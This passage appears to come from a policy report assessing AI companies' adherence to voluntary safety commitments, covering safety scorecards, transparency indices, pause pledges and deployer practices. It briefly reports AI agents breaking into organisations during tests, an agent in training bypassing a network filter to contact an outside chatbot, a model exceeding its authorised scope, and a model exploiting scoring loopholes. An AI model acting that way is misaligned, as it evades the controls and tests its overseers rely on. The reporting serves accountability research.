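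The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind (both C), Meta (D+), and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (both D-). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta's grade had risen since the previous edition in December 2025, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen.

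*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about how they build their main models, what those models can do and how people use them. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the 2025 average is not directly comparable with the 2024 one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used revised indicators, several of them harder to satisfy than before. Only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent the year before. Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but stopped doing so in 2025.

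Two other groups have followed up on the promise that companies made at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories that month and found that ten had not fully kept the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published frameworks without grading them. The December 2025 edition lists nine elements that most of them share, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for the model's *weights* (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) and conditions for halting development.

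About a dozen of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments are on METR's list of published frameworks. Z.ai, which signed under its old name, Zhipu AI, still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still asking Mistral for a full one at that time.

Companies report on themselves under the Hiroshima code. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round. An OECD article (2026) announced a simpler second version of the framework in May, and more than 50 organisations promised to complete it. The OECD planned to include reports received by 1 September in its next review.

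| Measurement | Evidence from | Coverage | Main result | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2023–24 | 16 companies, 30 indicators | Average 53% | Written policy, with some evidence of implementation |
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | 16 companies | Ten fell short | Written policy |
| Wan and colleagues | 2025 | 13 companies, 100 indicators | Average 41 out of 100 | Implementation, for transparency only |
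| METR | To December 2025 | About a dozen frameworks | Nine common elements | Written policy |
| Future of Life Institute | To June 2026 | 9 companies, 37 indicators | C+ to F | A mixture, from endorsement to some outside testing |
| OECD | 2025 | 25 organisations | Published answers, no scores | Endorsement and self-reported implementation |

These six judgements are not independent. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, another non-profit. All six also depend heavily on the same company documents.

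Endorsing voluntary commitments is a poor guide to how a company scores on safety and transparency. Mistral accepted the Seoul commitments, signed the European code of practice and the Paris Call, and promised the OECD a report. Yet it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index and was among the three lowest scorers for transparency. It didn't answer the institute's survey, so it may do more than the reviewers could see.

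### Which practices companies carry out

All sixteen companies in the White House study reported what their models can do, which takes little effort and serves as advertising. Fifteen also listed uses they consider inappropriate.

The companies scored best on marking AI-made content, with an average of 92 per cent, but that average is misleading because half of them made no models that produce pictures or sound and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which was still higher than for any other commitment. These eight had an unusual advantage, since an industry consortium had already written a technical specification that explained how to comply, and six of them sat on its steering committee.

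Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Secrecy is part of the reason, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But every indicator under this commitment was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, which reveals little about how its defences work. A company that wants to keep the details private could let a trusted inspector check them and publish the verdict.

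Companies scored an average of 34 per cent on *bug bounties*, the rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy cannot explain these low scores, because a bounty works only if people know about it. Wang and colleagues link the result to earlier research, which found that companies' unclear rules on outside testing left researchers who looked for flaws at risk of being sued.

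Some commitments were too vague to score with confidence. The companies promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", but only Google and Inflection published enough for the researchers to give them the point. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another team could reasonably have decided both cases differently.

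Money and legal risk probably explain more of the silence about training data. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the finished models. Rivals could learn from the first two, and copyright owners could use the data disclosures in court. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Customers may be able to change these incentives. The three most transparent companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. But with only thirteen companies, this could be a coincidence, and Amazon, which the researchers also class as business-focused, scored close to the average.

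Precise thresholds do not help much if crossing them has no consequences. METR notes that xAI's framework relies on numerical benchmarks more than most others. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers nevertheless gave xAI a D for its framework, because they found no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision whether to release a model.

Outside testing has the best evidence of *verified* implementation of any practice, but mostly at companies that already score well. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also tested many models in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but it tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without either company's involvement. By METR's account,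 neither company did anything wrong, but outsiders who test only a released model cannot check what its developer did before the release.

### Promises to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop developing them until the safeguards caught up. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

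Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It also thought that some of the strongest safeguards would require governments or the whole industry to act. In terms of the two-company game, Anthropic had concluded that it faced the prisoner's dilemma.

The argument is reasonable, but it makes the promise much less useful to everyone else. A firm commitment gives rivals some reason to expect restraint and to show restraint themselves. At most one company can have a comfortable lead, so if every company waits for one before pausing, none may ever pause. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. At Seoul, it had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. That promise had no exception for competition, which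 makes it hard to reconcile with the new policy.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, sometimes by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

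Anthropic's new policy requires regular reports on the risks of its models, and the institute credited the company with a comparatively detailed framework that includes third-party audits. METR reviewed part of the first risk report, from February, and published its assessment. Anthropic has therefore replaced a promise that outsiders could test only if the dangerous moment came with disclosures that they can examine several times a year. Even if those disclosures reveal a dangerous model, they don't oblige anyone to stop building it.

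A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

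OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter on the 20th and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

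These decisions count against the view that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. OpenAI gave up a product launch in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. But the companies paused after accidents that had already embarrassed them and attracted regulators' attention, so each had selfish reasons to stop. Neither case tested Anthropic's original promise to stop for as long as necessary *before* anything went wrong. The companies also chose the scope and length of the pauses themselves. The AI commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

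Companies are more willing to support a pause that would bind everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these offers depend on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders can verify. Nobody has specified what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

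Anthropic made one new promise without waiting for others when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Zvi's newsletter describes the evaluators OpenAI has since accepted as "somewhat embedded", so OpenAI has acted on its pledge, though perhaps not as fully as the wording suggested.

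### Organisations that use AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns developers. The OECD's second reporting framework is a partial exception because it has separate questions for deployers. The organisations that promised to complete it include Zalando, an online fashion retailer, and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. So far the OECD has published only their names, which is evidence that these organisations endorse the framework.

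Hospitals provide some direct evidence about the draft practice on independent testing. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65 per cent used predictive models, for instance to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44 per cent had checked them for bias. These local checks are close to the deployers' half of the draft practice. The results suggest that many hospitals test AI locally without international guidance, and that many others buy a model and trust the supplier. The hospitals reported on themselves, so the true figures may be lower.

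In 2024, Australia's National AI Centre reported that 78 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but that this was correct in only 29 per cent of cases. Its survey compared executives' general opinion with the specific practices they said they had carried out. Asking only for their opinion would have made Australian businesses look far more careful than they were.

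The same problem arises in counting how many deployers follow the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST doesn't certify users, so a bank that says it "uses" the framework may have rebuilt its procedures or only read the document. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are easier to interpret because they depend on an outside audit, but counting them misses organisations that follow the standard without paying for certification.

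### Disputes over the scores

Companies mainly object that the scorers miss much of what they do. In July 2025, when the Guardian asked Google DeepMind about an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, the company replied that its safety work went well beyond what the institute had captured. The institute largely concedes this, saying that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also says that it has to assume companies' official statements are true, so a score could be too high as well as too low.

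This objection applies more strongly to the study by Wang and colleagues. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. The researchers answered that the promises were public and that most companies could reveal more without harming their security or their business. That is a fair reason to want more disclosure, but the average of 53 per cent should be read as the share of promises with public evidence behind them, not the share that companies kept.

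Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the assessment. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports, and worked with the team to improve them, scored considerably higher. Some companies have since participated less. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports for the 2024 transparency index but left the researchers to compile them in 2025. In 2026, xAI failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the institute's index began.

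The institute's own views are another source of dispute. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A developer could reject that proposal and still test its models thoroughly. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Reviewers could ignore both indicators, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much weight each reviewer gave the indicators or how closely the reviewers agreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published all 480 of their scores with reasons.

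The institute's ranking does not seem to depend on its most contested domain, "existential safety", in which no company got more than a D+. In a rough check that converts the published letter grades to numbers and averages the other five domains, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta remain the top four, in the same order, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral remain at the bottom.

Scores for companies can still be a poor guide to the behaviour of their models. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan has launched a tracker that tests models directly. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing, with attacks succeeding in 2.3 per cent of cases. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes in the scoring in 62.8 per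 cent of a different set of tests, compared with 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A hospital choosing between these models would learn more from the results for each than from the C that Google and OpenAI both got in July. Gray Swan says it funds and controls these tests itself, though it has developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are among those it tests.

### Traces of the scientific panels

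None of these results can be traced to the Safety Report or the UN Panel, and the dates rule out a link for several of them. The White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and Anthropic's first safety policy all date from 2023, before Bengio's team had published anything. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence a month before the first full Safety Report appeared, and the Future of Life Institute stopped four weeks before the UN Panel's preliminary report. The companies at Seoul accepted their commitments within days of the interim Safety Report, too soon for it to have influenced the text much.

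Similarities between the Safety Report and company policies are weak evidence that the report influenced those policies, because the report may have drawn on them. The Safety Report describes existing company frameworks in its chapters on risk management and counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A company's policy may match those chapters because it was one of the frameworks described.

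The European code of practice is the most likely route for a panel's influence, since Bengio helped to lead work on both the code and the Safety Report. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher for transparency than those that had not. But more open companies may have been more willing to sign, and any effect of signing could have come from the law behind the code. It would also be hard to separate the influence of the Safety Report from that of the experts who worked on both texts.

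Timing can also suggest an influence that wasn't there. The UN Panel published its brief on AI agents on 21 September 2026, and within four days OpenAI announced its broadest pause. But OpenAI attributes the decision to the agent that got past its network filter the day before the brief came out.
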